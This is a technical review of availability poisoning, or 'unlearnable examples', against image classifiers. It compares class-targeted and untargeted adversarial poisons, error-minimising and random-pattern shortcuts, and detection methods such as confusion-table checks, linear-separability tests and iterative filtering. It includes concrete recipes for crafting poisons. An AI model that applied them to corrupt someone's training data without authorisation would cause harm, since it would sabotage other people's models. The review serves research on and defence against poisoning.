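In an even scatter, the diagonal of the table is empty because a successful attack always moves a picture out of its own class. Frog features, for example, appear with every label except "frog", so a victim can learn that they are evidence against that label. On a clean picture of a frog, this evidence counts against only the right answer. A victim that relied on it alone would choose among the nine wrong labels and score 0%, while one that had learned nothing would score 10%.

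This requires the victim to rely heavily on evidence that says very little about the training labels. The toy score from the previous section, which added visible evidence $R_c$ and faint evidence $N_{g(c)}$, shows how hard that is. With an even scatter there is no mapping g to learn, and the best that the victim can do with the faint evidence is to subtract it:

$$s_c(x)=a\,R_c(x)-b\,N_c(x).$$

An airplane picture with faint cat features of strength m scores a for "airplane", −mb for "cat" and 0 for the other eight classes, where a and b are weights. Both weights start at zero, so each class begins with a probability of one tenth. The cross-entropy loss then pushes a up at a rate of 0.9 and b at a rate of 0.1m, so b grows only m/9 times as fast as a. This ratio falls further during training, because once the network gives "cat" almost no probability, lowering its score barely reduces the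 loss.

With m = 3, b never exceeds a third of a. A clean cat then scores at least two thirds of a for "cat" and 0 for every other class, so the victim classifies it correctly. With the fixed mapping and the same m, b was three times a, and the victim classified the cat as an airplane. In this toy model, a scattered poison needs m above 9 for b to exceed a even briefly, while a fixed mapping needs only m above 1. With 1,000 classes, the scattered poison would need m above 999.

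The toy model leaves out a lot, including pictures with ambiguous shapes, where even weak evidence could change the answer. But the untargeted CIFAR-10 poison that reduced Fowl and colleagues' victim model to 6.25% accuracy probably didn't spread its evidence evenly across classes.

### Which experiments test the explanation

The explanation has two parts, and the evidence for the first is much better. The first is that a poison works better when the injected features predict the training label. The second is that untargeted attacks on datasets with many classes fail because they concentrate on a few targets.

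Some of it comes from networks that learn without labels. Wang and colleagues also trained four kinds of contrastive learner on the poisoned pictures. These networks use no labels until the end, when a linear classifier learns to turn their features into class scores. Wang and colleagues trained this last classifier on the poisoned pictures too. The ranking of the two attacks reversed:

| Dataset and victim | Class-targeted | Untargeted |
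|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained with labels | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-10, contrastive | 48.4–53.8% | 31.5–44.0% |
| CIFAR-100, trained with labels | 3.2% | 42.7% |
| CIFAR-100, contrastive | 25.6–28.8% | 9.8–14.0% |

The untargeted CIFAR-100 perturbations are therefore strong enough to ruin a network. The same pictures that left an ordinary victim at 42.7% accuracy left the contrastive ones at 14% or below. The perturbations seem to lack a useful relation to the labels, which matters most when labels guide all of training. The class-targeted poison does less harm to networks that learn without labels, as expected from the earlier work on self-supervised learning, but the untargeted one on CIFAR-100 does more.

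For contrastive victims, Wang and colleagues point to a gap in how evenly a network's features spread out for clean and poisoned pictures, rather than to the mapping. Across 16 kinds of poison on CIFAR-10, a larger gap went with lower accuracy (correlation −0.88). The gap was 0.77 for the untargeted poison and 0.44 for the class-targeted one. If the features of clean and poisoned pictures differ this much, a last layer that works on poisoned pictures won't work on clean ones, whether or not the attack used a regular mapping.

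Wang and colleagues also made the attack harder. They trained the crafting network with the strong crops, colour changes and greyscale conversion used in contrastive learning, and applied the same alterations while computing the perturbations. Targeting then made a clear difference to ordinary victims even on CIFAR-10. Their accuracy was 9.2% with the class-targeted poison and 29.7% with the untargeted one. On four other architectures, accuracy ranged from 8.9% to 12.1% with the class-targeted poison and from 27.8% to 43.5% with the untargeted one. Together with Fowl and colleagues' results at 4/255, this suggests that the tie on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is a special case, in which both attacks are so strong that the choice of target doesn't matter.

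Tao and colleagues made a related comparison, though without an untargeted poison. They pushed each class towards a fixed target. A ResNet-18 scored 15.70% when each picture had its own perturbation and 9.40% when all the pictures in a class shared one. The more regular signal did more damage, as the explanation predicts, but a perturbation shared by a whole class is also easier to learn, whatever features it contains.

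Results for class-targeted poisons also vary between papers. With the same budget and victim architecture that gave 15.70%, Fowl and colleagues got 7.25% and Wang and colleagues 9.5%. Tao and colleagues may have run a shorter attack, since they report a total crafting time of 38.5 minutes, training included, far less than Fowl and colleagues needed. Fowl and colleagues claim that the class-targeted version is more stable, but they mean across repeated runs of one procedure, not across different implementations.

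The choice of mapping seems to matter less than having one. *Self-Ensemble Protection* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) used a shift of five on CIFAR-10 and 50 on CIFAR-100, where Fowl and colleagues had used a shift of three. It computed the perturbations against several saved stages of the crafting network's training at once, and moved each picture's internal features towards the average for the target class. The ResNet-18 victims reached 4.73% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.65% on CIFAR-100. Because the attack changed along with the mapping, the lower accuracy doesn't show that five is a better shift than three.

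Their shift of five makes the victim's mistakes harder to interpret. It pairs up the ten classes so that each is the target of the other, and the victim therefore makes the same mistakes whether it follows the mapping or reverses it. Chen and colleagues also noticed that their victims tended to assign clean pictures to one particular class, which could change during training. So even when the poison's targets are a permutation of the classes, the victim's errors may not follow one as neatly.

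### Random targets and a single target

A direct test of the scatter pattern would perturb each picture toward a random wrong class and keep its original label. The relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues don't test this, because they labelled each picture with its target class, so the injected features predicted the label equally well with random and fixed targets. If the original labels are kept, the visible shapes match them in both cases, and only the predictive value of the injected features changes. If the explanation is right, random targets should make a much weaker poison than fixed ones, especially with many classes.

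Chen and colleagues tested something close to extreme concentration. They added features of class 0 to the CIFAR-10 pictures of all nine other classes, left the class 0 pictures clean, and trained a network on the modified dataset. The network put every test image into class 0, for an accuracy of 10%. This fits poorly with the hypothesis, under which one might have expected the network to ignore features that nine labels share.

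The likely reason is that the features still separated one label from the rest. Every training picture without a perturbation had the label 0, so the network could learn to predict class 0 whenever the perturbation was missing, as it is in every clean test picture. This cue gives 0.47 bits of information about the label, exactly as much as the concentrated pattern in the invented example, so the damage depends on which class the network learns to predict for clean pictures as well as on the amount of information.

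The experiment shows that a network doesn't always ignore concentrated features. It doesn't refute Fowl and colleagues' account of ImageNet, though, because their untargeted attack perturbed every class and so left no clean class to act as a default. Testing the hypothesis properly would require varying the concentration of the targets while perturbing every class equally strongly.

### Protecting some faces in a larger dataset

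The effect of leaving some classes clean is also relevant to the face-recognition result. Fowl and colleagues chose 50 people at random from the WebFace collection and perturbed only their training photographs, using the class-targeted attack at 8/255 against a pretrained face-recognition model. They then trained an Inception-ResNet, a large convolutional network, on these photographs and the unaltered photographs of the other 10,525 people.

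With no protection, the network recognised the 50 people 86% of the time. Huang and colleagues' error-minimising noise lowered this to 16%, and the class-targeted poison lowered it to 8%. Clean data had largely restored accuracy on CIFAR-10, but here none of the clean training pictures showed the people the poison was meant to protect.

This is good evidence that the attack can protect a chosen group, which is closer to how a social media company might use it. But Fowl and colleagues report no untargeted version of the test, so we can't tell from it whether a fixed target is better than a free choice. The protected people may also have been hard to recognise for a reason that doesn't depend on a regular mapping. In another of Chen and colleagues' experiments, classes 0 to 4 of CIFAR-10 were clean, while the pictures of classes 5 to 9 contained features of classes 0 to 4. The network did well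 on the clean classes but put all clean test pictures of the other five into classes 0 to 4. A face-recognition network could similarly learn that an unperturbed photograph belongs to someone outside the protected group.

### Which attack a paper means

Later papers that cite Fowl and colleagues don't always say which of the two attacks they mean, and on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet the choice of attack can completely change a comparison. Liu and colleagues use the class-targeted version as their baseline. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, define the attack only as maximising the loss on the true label, which is the untargeted version. They conclude that neural tangent generalization attacks, which derive the poison from a mathematical approximation of very wide networks, can compete with it. This may not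 hold for the class-targeted version.

Chen and colleagues describe their baseline as targeted, but the 6.25% they list for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 is the figure Fowl and colleagues report for the untargeted attack. The mistake makes little difference on CIFAR-10, where the class-targeted figure is 7.25%. On ImageNet, the same mistake would replace the class-targeted figure of 1.45% with the untargeted figure of 36.63%.

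## Does the damage need features of another class, or would any easy signal do?

A simpler explanation is that the poison adds a signal that predicts the training labels more easily than the picture does, so the victim network learns the signal instead. If so, the signal would work equally well whether it resembled a cat or meant nothing. Researchers call such a signal a shortcut. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, give the example of a network that recognises cows by the grass behind them and fails when the grass is missing.

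### Error-minimising noise

The clearest example is Huang and colleagues' error-minimising noise, which left the victim at 19.85% accuracy in Fowl and colleagues' comparison. In the notation used for the other attacks, the poisoner solves

$$\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\;\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in\mathcal{T}}L\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

Both levels of the optimisation lower the loss on the true label. The poisoner starts with a randomly initialised network, trains it for a few steps on the perturbed pictures, and then adjusts the perturbations to lower the loss further. The poisoner alternates between these two stages until the loss falls below a set threshold. Huang and colleagues reasoned that a network with almost no loss has almost no gradient, and so has nothing left to learn from the pictures.

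The random start is important because a network trained together with the perturbations can settle on almost any pattern that goes with the label. The objective doesn't push the pattern towards another class, and the pattern doesn't have to occur in clean pictures. If the poisoner instead used a network frozen after clean training, lowering the loss on "dog" would add dog features to dog pictures, and a victim that learned those features would classify clean dogs correctly.

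### Can a linear classifier read the perturbations?

To find out how simple the injected signals are, Yu and colleagues separated the perturbations from their pictures. They gave each perturbation the label of its picture and trained two small networks on the perturbations alone. One was a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the pixel values for each class and picks the highest. The table gives their accuracy on the data they trained on:

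| Training data | Linear classifier | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean CIFAR-10 pictures | 49.9% | 70.1% |
| Error-minimising noise | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Class-targeted adversarial perturbations | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Untargeted adversarial perturbations | 91.5% | 99.9% |

The perturbations are therefore linearly separable, or nearly so. A linear classifier with 3,072 inputs can't fit 50,000 arbitrary labels, so this isn't just memorisation. The lower figure for the untargeted attack makes sense because that attack doesn't tie each label to the features of a single class.

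These results show that the signals are easy to learn, but not that this causes the damage. Yu and colleagues tested whether it does by making signals unrelated to the pictures. For each class, they drew random points around a different corner of a high-dimensional cube, enlarged each coordinate into a block of 8 by 8 pixels, and added the faint patterns to the pictures of that class. This took less than three seconds for CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered pictures classified 13.54% of clean test pictures correctly. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, its accuracy fell from 79.7% to 11.0%.

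A poisoner can therefore ruin a network without using features of any other class, but the signal has to survive the victim's training routine. When Yu and colleagues did not enlarge the signal into blocks, the victims, which trained with random crops and flips, remained highly accurate on clean pictures.

### A counterexample, and an attempt to remove the signal

Yu and colleagues proposed that these poisons all work because their perturbations are linearly separable. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated the test on more poisons and found an exception, autoregressive noise, in which each pixel's value depends on its neighbours. A linear classifier could fit only 39.58% of these perturbations, compared with 53.88% of clean pictures. The poison still reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 13.77%.

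Linear separability is therefore not necessary. However, a simple two-layer convolutional network can separate autoregressive noise, so the result is compatible with a broader shortcut account, in which the signal only has to be easy for the victim's kind of network to learn.

If a poison works through a linear signal, removing that signal should make the pictures useful again. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tried this with a method called orthogonal projection. A scraper has only the poisoned pictures, so the method looks for the signal there:

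1. Train a linear classifier on the poisoned pictures. On CIFAR-10, this gives a matrix W with 3,072 rows and one column per class.
2. Use a QR decomposition to find ten perpendicular unit vectors that span the same directions as the columns of W. These vectors form the matrix Q.
3. Replace each picture x with $x-QQ^{\top}x$, which removes everything in the picture that lies along those ten directions.
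4. Train an ordinary network on the new pictures.

The table compares the results with two other measurements from the same paper. The last column gives the highest accuracy that each poisoned network reached with a new last layer in the retraining experiment described earlier.

| Poison | Linear fit to perturbations | Victim accuracy | After projection | Best with new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
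| Class-targeted adversarial | 100% | 7.96% | 14.74% | 69.99% |
| Error-minimising, one per picture | 100% | 24.56% | 65.17% | 39.56% |
| Autoregressive | 39.58% | 13.77% | 13.03% | 58.73% |
| Yu and colleagues' random patterns | 100% | 25.75% | 87.99% | 43.31% |
| Random noise, one pattern per class | 100% | 10.03% | 90.37% | 66.79% |

Projection almost completely removes the effect of a pattern shared by a whole class. It does very little against adversarial poisons, although a linear classifier fits their perturbations perfectly. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out that the perturbed pictures, unlike the perturbations alone, are not separable. The linear classifier in step 1 therefore fails to isolate the injected signal from the picture content. This failure isn't evidence that the perturbations contain features of another class, because projection also fails on autoregressive noise.

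The same distinction probably explains an apparent contradiction. Zhu and colleagues write that adversarial poisons have poor linear separability, close to that of clean data, but both earlier groups found the opposite for the perturbations alone. The claim by Zhu and colleagues therefore most likely holds only for the poisoned images.

The last column also weakens the retraining experiment as evidence that adversarial perturbations contribute useful features. Random noise contributes no useful features, yet it gives 66.79%, almost as much as the adversarial poison, so the victim must have learned useful features from the pictures themselves.

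How the victim's features change during training is better evidence. With random or autoregressive noise, the victim learns useful features in the first few epochs and then gradually loses them. With adversarial poisons, its features keep improving throughout training. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues attribute the difference to adversarial perturbations containing features that networks use to classify pictures. However, they saw the same steady improvement with neural tangent generalization attacks, so it isn't unique to adversarial examples.

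### Shallow networks resist adversarial poisons

If a victim learned whatever a linear classifier could read in the perturbations, even very small networks would be vulnerable. Zhu and colleagues trained networks of different depths on poisons made with a ResNet-18, and tested them on clean CIFAR-10 pictures:

| Victim | Clean training | Error-minimising noise | Adversarial poison |
|---|---|---|---|
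| Two layers, fully connected | 56.15% | 32.50% | 55.78% |
| Three layers, fully connected | 62.12% | 28.54% | 61.03% |
| LeNet-5, a small convolutional network | 80.68% | 26.30% | 31.38% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.45% | 24.17% | 11.21% |

The adversarial poison lowered the two-layer network's accuracy by less than half a point. Yet Yu and colleagues had trained a two-layer network to separate the same kind of perturbation almost perfectly without the images. How easily a network can separate the perturbations alone is therefore a poor guide to how much harm they do.

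On the feature account, adversarial perturbations barely affect a small fully connected network because it may be unable to extract the patterns that a ResNet-18 uses, so it can't learn them under the wrong label. But autoregressive noise also barely affects the two- and three-layer networks, which score 56.75% and 62.02%, and nobody designed that noise to contain class features. Both poisons may contain patterns that a deep convolutional network can pick out much more easily than a shallow network can.

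### The mutual-information account

Zhu and colleagues explain the effect of depth using the mutual information between a network's clean and poisoned features. In a linear classifier, the features are the pixels, and a faint perturbation removes little information about them. A deep network can amplify a small change in the pixels into a large change in its features.

Let Z stand for the clean features and Z′ for the poisoned ones. Then

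$$I(Z;Z')=H(Z')-H(Z'\mid Z),$$

where H is entropy, a measure of how varied the features are. For a given poisoning method and training routine, Zhu and colleagues treat the last term as constant. They also assume that the poisoned features within each class are roughly Gaussian, so their entropy falls as their covariance shrinks. A poisoner can then lower the mutual information by making pictures with the same label look more alike to the network.

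They built a poison on this principle. It pulls together the features of pictures with the same label and pushes apart those of pictures with different labels, while a surrogate network trains on the perturbed pictures. ResNet-18 victims scored 9.95% on CIFAR-10, 1.17% on CIFAR-100 and 1.03% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, all close to chance. Even the two-layer network scored only 17.82%. They also tested the principle by adding a penalty on mutual information to error-minimising noise, which lowered the victim's accuracy from 24.17% to 15.62%.

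Like error-minimising noise, this poison has no target class. It makes the label easy to read from the perturbation, as the shortcut account also requires, so the two explanations largely overlap. Mutual information can't show whether the damage needs wrong-class features, because it is measured on the features before the last layer assigns labels to them. A network with good features and a last layer that swapped "cat" and "airplane" would label cats as airplanes but still have normal mutual information.

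### Poisons made with a linear classifier

Liu and colleagues built their poison, perturbation-induced linearization, using nothing more complex than a linear classifier f trained on clean pictures. For each picture x with label y, they looked for the perturbation δ that minimises

$$\lambda\,L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f(\delta),y\big)+(1-\lambda)\,L_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x-\delta),\,\text{uniform}\big),$$

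with λ = 0.9, and published x − δ. The first term, a cross-entropy loss, makes δ alone look like class y to the linear classifier. The second pushes the classifier's prediction for the published picture towards equal probabilities for all classes. Making the CIFAR-10 poison took about 40 seconds, compared with 11 hours for the class-targeted adversarial poison in the same tests. A ResNet-18 trained on it scored 12.77%, and four other architectures scored between 14.05% and 20.32%.

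This result supports the shortcut account less strongly than it seems to, because δ is subtracted from the picture. The classifier learned from clean pictures, so for a dog picture, δ is a pattern that it treats as evidence for "dog". Publishing x − δ removes or reverses that evidence, much as an untargeted attack on a linear classifier would. A victim that associates the reversed pattern with "dog" will count the ordinary pattern in a clean dog picture against "dog". Yu and colleagues' random patterns are therefore better evidence that a meaningless signal is enough.

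Liu and colleagues also tested whether victim networks classify by the perturbation or by the picture. They added perturbations from the training set to randomly chosen clean test pictures and measured how often the prediction matched the perturbation's label. The rate was 96.36% for networks trained on Liu and colleagues' own poison and 99.52% for networks trained on autoregressive noise, so the picture had almost no effect on these networks' predictions when it conflicted with the perturbation. The rate was only 17.97% for a version of error-minimising noise designed to withstand adversarial training, so the result doesn't hold for every poison.

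Their broader hypothesis is that all these poisons make a deep network behave more like a linear one. As a proxy for linearity, they measured how much accuracy a network loses under the fast gradient sign method. When half the training data was poisoned, an attack with a budget of 1/255 reduced accuracy by 9.6 to 25.4 points more than it did for networks trained without the poison. Class-targeted adversarial poisons had the largest effect. But any network that relies on faint patterns will be easy to attack, whether or not it is close to linear, so these results fit the feature account equally well.

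### Where the accounts predict different things

A victim that relies on a meaningless signal has little evidence left when it classifies clean test pictures, because they don't contain the signal. Its accuracy should be near chance, and its mistakes should have no particular relation to how the poisoner made the signal. Features of another class do occur in clean pictures of that class, so a victim that relies on them should make specific mistakes that reverse the label mapping. Relabelling the poisoned pictures to match their injected features should also make them useful for training again. Fowl and colleagues' heatmaps and relabelling experiment agree with both predictions, neither of which would be expected from a meaningless signal. For example, relabelling Yu and colleagues' random patterns shouldn't help a network classify clean pictures, since those patterns don't occur in them.

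Overall accuracy is a weaker test, because adversarial poisons don't always push the victim below chance. In Liu and colleagues' standard set-up, the class-targeted poison left the victim with 19.11% accuracy. A bare shortcut can also push accuracy on the poisoned classes below chance if the poisoner leaves other classes clean. When Yu and colleagues added random patterns to just one CIFAR-10 class, the victim recognised only 2.7% of clean pictures from that class, but 94.7% of those from the other nine. As in Chen and colleagues' experiments, the victim had presumably learned to treat a missing pattern as a sign that a picture belonged to one of the clean classes.

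Researchers also disagree about whether accuracy below chance is desirable. Liu and colleagues prefer a poison that reduces the victim network to chance, because a network with very low accuracy may still have learned useful features and attached them to the wrong classes. By that standard, a class-targeted poison that works as intended protects the pictures less well than one that leaves the victim at chance accuracy (10%).

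The shortcut and feature accounts are compatible. The shortcut account explains why the victim learns to rely on an adversarial perturbation, which predicts the label and is easy to learn. The feature account explains which mistakes the victim then makes on clean pictures. An easy signal is enough to cause severe damage, but mistakes that follow the mapping require features of another class.

### Why the picture content loses

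The visible content of a poisoned picture also matches its label, so the victim could have learned that instead of the perturbation. One reason it doesn't may be that many faint changes add up. Suppose a poison adds the same pattern of +8 and −8 brightness levels to all 3,072 values of every dog picture. If a network multiplies each value by the sign of the pattern at that position, sums the results, and divides by √3,072 to keep the scale fixed, the pattern adds 8 × √3,072, or about 443, to the result. If the original values vary independently with a standard deviation of 60 levels, the result also has a standard deviation of 60 across unpoisoned pictures. The invisible pattern therefore shifts it by more than seven standard deviations, while the visible content of dog pictures varies greatly in pose, colour and background. Adversarial perturbations vary from picture to picture, so their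 advantage is smaller than in this example.

Victim models don't always rely on the injected signal from the start. In Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' experiments with autoregressive and random noise, the models began to learn the picture content, and their accuracy on clean pictures rose in the first epochs. Accuracy then fell to around chance as they came to rely on the signal.

Whether that happens depends partly on the victim's early layers. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on poisoned CIFAR-10 data. It scored 18.47% with error-minimising noise and 13.91% with autoregressive noise. When they started with a network pretrained on natural images and froze the first two of its four blocks, it scored 64.93% and 79.27%. Freezing the last two blocks instead gave 43.15% and 12.41%, so the early layers mattered more for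 both poisons. The researchers suggest that the pretrained early layers respond mainly to patterns found in natural images and filter out the unnatural noise.

The comparison didn't include Fowl and colleagues' adversarial poisons. If those poisons contain features that ordinary networks already use, frozen early layers should let more of the signal through, and the poisons should keep more of their effect.

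## Can a victim detect a fixed label mapping?

A victim who suspects a dataset can test whether someone altered the pictures, or whether the trained network's mistakes follow one fixed mapping. The main published detectors test only for the first. To find a mapping, the victim has to see which wrong labels the network gives to pictures the poisoner never altered.

### Why ordinary validation can miss the attack

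People normally check a new network by measuring its accuracy on a held-back part of the training set. If the whole set is poisoned, the held-back airplane pictures also contain faint cat features and carry the label "airplane". A network that has learned to associate cat features with "airplane" therefore classifies these pictures correctly.

Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, measured the effect for five CIFAR-10 poisons, including error-minimising noise and autoregressive noise. Their networks correctly classified 99.98% to 100% of held-out poisoned pictures, but only 10.02% to 15.27% of clean ones. None of the five used adversarial examples. In a different test, described below, accuracy on held-out pictures was 99.96% for an error-maximising poison.

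A partly poisoned set can also pass validation, because the clean pictures teach the network to classify clean pictures well. In *Unlearnable Examples Detection via Iterative Filtering*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested five poisons on CIFAR-10. On average, the networks scored 91.78% on clean test pictures when 60% of the training set was poisoned, and 87.47% when 80% was. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) also found that mixing poisoned pictures with clean ones changed accuracy only slightly compared with clean training. In such cases the victim has little reason to suspect poisoning, but has also lost little accuracy.

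### What a few trusted pictures reveal

Ten clean, correctly labelled pictures are enough to reveal that something has gone wrong. A network with 95% accuracy would get five or fewer right in only about one in 16,000 such tests, whereas a network trained on the class-targeted poison will usually get one or none right.

Showing that accuracy is below chance takes more pictures. With 1,000 pictures in ten classes, a network that guesses scores 10% with a standard error of 0.95 points, so a score of 7.25% is about three standard errors below chance. With 100 pictures, the same score would be less than one standard error below chance. Class-targeted poisons also don't always push accuracy below chance, as Liu and colleagues' result of 19.11% shows.

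A confusion table gives more information. It has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, and a good network's largest entries lie on the diagonal. With Fowl and colleagues' shift of three, the largest entries should instead be for cats classified as airplanes, frogs as cats, trucks as frogs, and so on. These entries should form a permutation, with exactly one in each row and column, that reverses the poisoner's mapping.

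Such a pattern is unlikely to arise by accident. If the most common mistake for each of ten classes were chosen at random from the nine wrong labels, the ten mistakes would form a permutation about once in 2,600 tries. Ordinary mistakes aren't random, since networks tend to confuse similar classes such as cats and dogs, so the victim should also check that the entries are large and pair classes that look nothing alike.

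Other problems in the training data should give different tables. These are mostly predictions from the mechanisms described earlier, not measured tables:

| Training data | Accuracy on held-out pictures from the same set | Confusion table on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Random label noise | Limited by the share of correct labels | Diagonal still largest, mistakes widely spread |
| Error-minimising noise | Near 100% | No particular link between true and predicted class, perhaps one crowded column |
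| Untargeted adversarial poison | Near 100% | Large entries off the diagonal, with some columns used several times and others hardly at all |
| Class-targeted adversarial poison | Near 100% | One large entry in each row and column, off the diagonal |

Random label noise is the easiest to detect. If someone replaces 40% of the labels in a ten-class dataset with random ones, about 64% of the labels are still correct, because a random label is right a tenth of the time. No network can reliably score higher than that on the held-out labels, so ordinary validation reveals the problem.

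Error-minimising noise has no target class to reverse. Zhu, Yu and Gao's victim networks scored 10.09%, 10.10% and 10.05% on three architectures, close to the exact 10% a network would get by putting every test picture into one class. Evenly scattered guesses would also average 10%, so we can't tell from accuracy alone which pattern of predictions these networks produce.

An untargeted poison is harder to distinguish from a class-targeted one. If the attack pushed both cats and dogs towards "frog", the victim's model should divide clean frogs between "cat" and "dog". If it pushed nothing towards "ship", the model may still recognise ships by their shape. But on CIFAR-10, an untargeted attack can happen to push most images in each class towards a different wrong class, and the table of predictions would then look much like a permutation. The victim can therefore use the pattern to infer how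 the injected features line up with the labels, but not whether the poisoner chose the mapping in advance.

A permutation can also have an innocent cause, such as a numbering mistake. If the training set and the trusted set number their classes in different orders, a good network will appear to make consistent errors, such as labelling every cat an airplane. The victim can check for this by looking at a few training pictures that have the predicted number. They will show cats if the numbering is mistaken, and correctly labelled airplanes if the data is poisoned.

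Fowl and colleagues published a heatmap of the permutation as evidence for how the poison works, but did not turn it into a detector. The number of clean pictures a reliable test needs depends on the size of the off-diagonal entries, which may be smaller for other mappings and attacks. For example, Chen and colleagues' victim models tended to put clean pictures into one class even though the poison used a permutation.

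### Testing a whole dataset without clean pictures

A victim with no trusted pictures can still look for signs that the data are too easy to learn. Many perturbations are linearly separable, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out that testing the perturbations alone normally requires the clean originals, because each perturbation is the difference between a poisoned picture and its original. Zhu, Yu and Gao instead apply the finding to the poisoned pictures, which the victim has.

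Their first theorem covers random noise that is the same for every picture in a class, with each pixel value moved up or down by ε. For N pictures with d pixel values each, in C classes, the poisoned dataset is linearly separable with probability at least

$$1-NC\left(2e^{-d\epsilon^2/18}+e^{-d/32}\right).$$

A second theorem gives the same result for noise made of k uniform blocks, with k in place of d. Neither theorem covers perturbations that differ from image to image, as adversarial ones do.

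The first bound also guarantees nothing at the perturbation sizes used in practice. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 pictures, ten classes and 3,072 pixel values per picture, the formula gives about −845,000 at ε = 8/255 and becomes positive only when ε reaches about 73/255. Yet in the experiment, a linear classifier correctly classified 49,963 of the 50,000 pictures poisoned with this kind of noise at 8/255.

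The paper proposes two tests, and both call a dataset poisoned if accuracy exceeds 70%:

1. *Simple Networks Detection* trains a linear classifier or a two-layer network on the dataset and measures its accuracy on the same pictures. Such small networks can't fit ordinary photographs well.
2. The *Bias-shifting Noise Test* adds a large constant to every pixel value of the training pictures, equal to plus or minus half the full brightness range. It then trains a ResNet-18 and measures accuracy on held-out pictures. The shift spoils much of what the network would learn from ordinary pictures, but many injected signals survive it.

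On CIFAR-10, the tests gave these accuracies, where a higher number means that the data look more suspicious:

| Dataset | Linear classifier | Two-layer network | Shift of −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 46.53% | 57.33% | 49.08% |
| Error-minimising noise, one per picture | 99.99% | 99.77% | 97.85% |
| Error-maximising noise | 82.48% | 97.52% | 99.96% |
| Autoregressive noise | 46.96% | 96.75% | 90.96% |
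| Poison made for contrastive learners | 47.49% | 56.87% | 81.31% |
| Convolution-based poison | 97.89% | 80.40% | 13.62% |

At least one test detected each of the 18 poisons tried on CIFAR-10, but no single test detected every poison. The linear classifier was the least reliable. It missed error-maximising noise on CIFAR-100, where it scored 37.41%, compared with 31.71% on clean pictures. The two-layer network easily detected that poison, scoring 83.34%.

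The paper reports no false positives at the 70% threshold, meaning that no clean dataset was flagged as poisoned. But it tested only three clean datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet), so the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level. The linear classifier missed six poisoned datasets, the two-layer network missed one, and the shift tests missed one or two, depending on the direction of the shift.

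The fixed threshold is also a problem because some clean datasets are easy to classify. A linear classifier correctly classifies more than 90% of MNIST's handwritten digits, so the first test would flag MNIST as poisoned. A victim would do better to compare the accuracy with accuracy on a clean dataset of similar difficulty, if one exists.

Strong data augmentation can also hide the signal. When Zhu, Yu and Gao applied the strong crops and colour changes used in contrastive learning, the two-layer network fitted only 27.41% of clean CIFAR-10 images and about the same share of images with error-minimising noise. The victim therefore has to run this test without strong augmentation.

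The shift test was less sensitive when only part of the data was poisoned. It still flagged all five poisons in the comparison when 60% of the data was poisoned, with accuracies between 73.06% and 78.77%, but only two when 40% was poisoned. The comparison did not include error-maximising noise.

#### Whether these results cover the class-targeted attack

The error-maximising poison is the closest these tests come to the attack of Fowl and colleagues. But "error-maximising" normally describes the untargeted attack, and Zhu, Yu and Gao take this poison from another paper, so the result can't count as a test of class-targeted adversarial poisons.

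Even if the tests flagged the class-targeted poison, that would only show that the dataset contains some strong, easily learned signal. Error-minimising noise produces the same result without any label mapping.

### Finding individual poisoned pictures

A scraper whose dataset mixes clean and poisoned pictures may want to discard the poisoned ones. The 2026 paper by Zhu and colleagues lists linear separability, iterative filtering, an edge-pixel detector and dataset watermarking as recent ways to detect poisoned data. In *Detecting and Corrupting Convolution-based Unlearnable Examples*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) designed the edge-pixel detector for poisons that multiply each class's pictures by a convolution pattern instead of adding a faint adversarial perturbation.

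Iterative filtering is more general. It relies on the fact that a network usually learns a poison's signal before it learns ordinary picture content. When Yu, Zheng and colleagues trained on a half-poisoned dataset, accuracy on unseen pictures with error-minimising noise rose to nearly 100% within a few epochs, while accuracy on clean pictures rose slowly. Their method uses this gap:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves. Train a new network on one half and stop early.
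2. Test it on the other half. Treat pictures that it gets wrong as probably clean, and move each to a new class, so that a suspected clean airplane becomes "clean airplane" instead of "airplane".
3. Repeat with a new split. The network now has a separate label for clean airplanes, so it is less likely to call one "airplane", and the gap between clean and poisoned pictures widens.
4. Once during the process, train a network only on the pictures that still have their original labels, and use it to recover poisoned pictures that ended up in the clean classes by mistake.
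5. Stop when a round moves no more than 2% of the dataset.

On CIFAR-10, the method sorted this share of all pictures correctly:

| Poison | 20% poisoned | 40% poisoned | 60% poisoned | 80% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 83.3% | 88.9% | 95.9% | 98.1% |
| One changed pixel per picture | 91.1% | 92.9% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Random patterns in blocks | 79.3% | 80.2% | 94.0% | 96.1% |
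| Autoregressive noise | 78.7% | 60.0% | 40.8% | 82.4% |
| *Same answer for every picture* | 80% | 60% | 60% | 80% |

The last row is the baseline: labeling every picture clean is 80% accurate when 20% are poisoned. At that ratio, iterative filtering did worse than the baseline on random patterns and autoregressive noise. It worked well on most types of poison when most of the pictures were poisoned, which is also when poisons do the most damage.

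The paper's reported error rates are hard to use as false-positive rates. For autoregressive noise at 20% poisoned, it reports a false acceptance rate of 78.0% and a false rejection rate of 20.0%. Under the paper's formulas, those rates imply an overall accuracy of at most 68.4%, but the paper reports 78.7%. The numbers fit better if 78.0% is the share of flagged pictures that are clean and 20.0% is the share of passed pictures that are poisoned.

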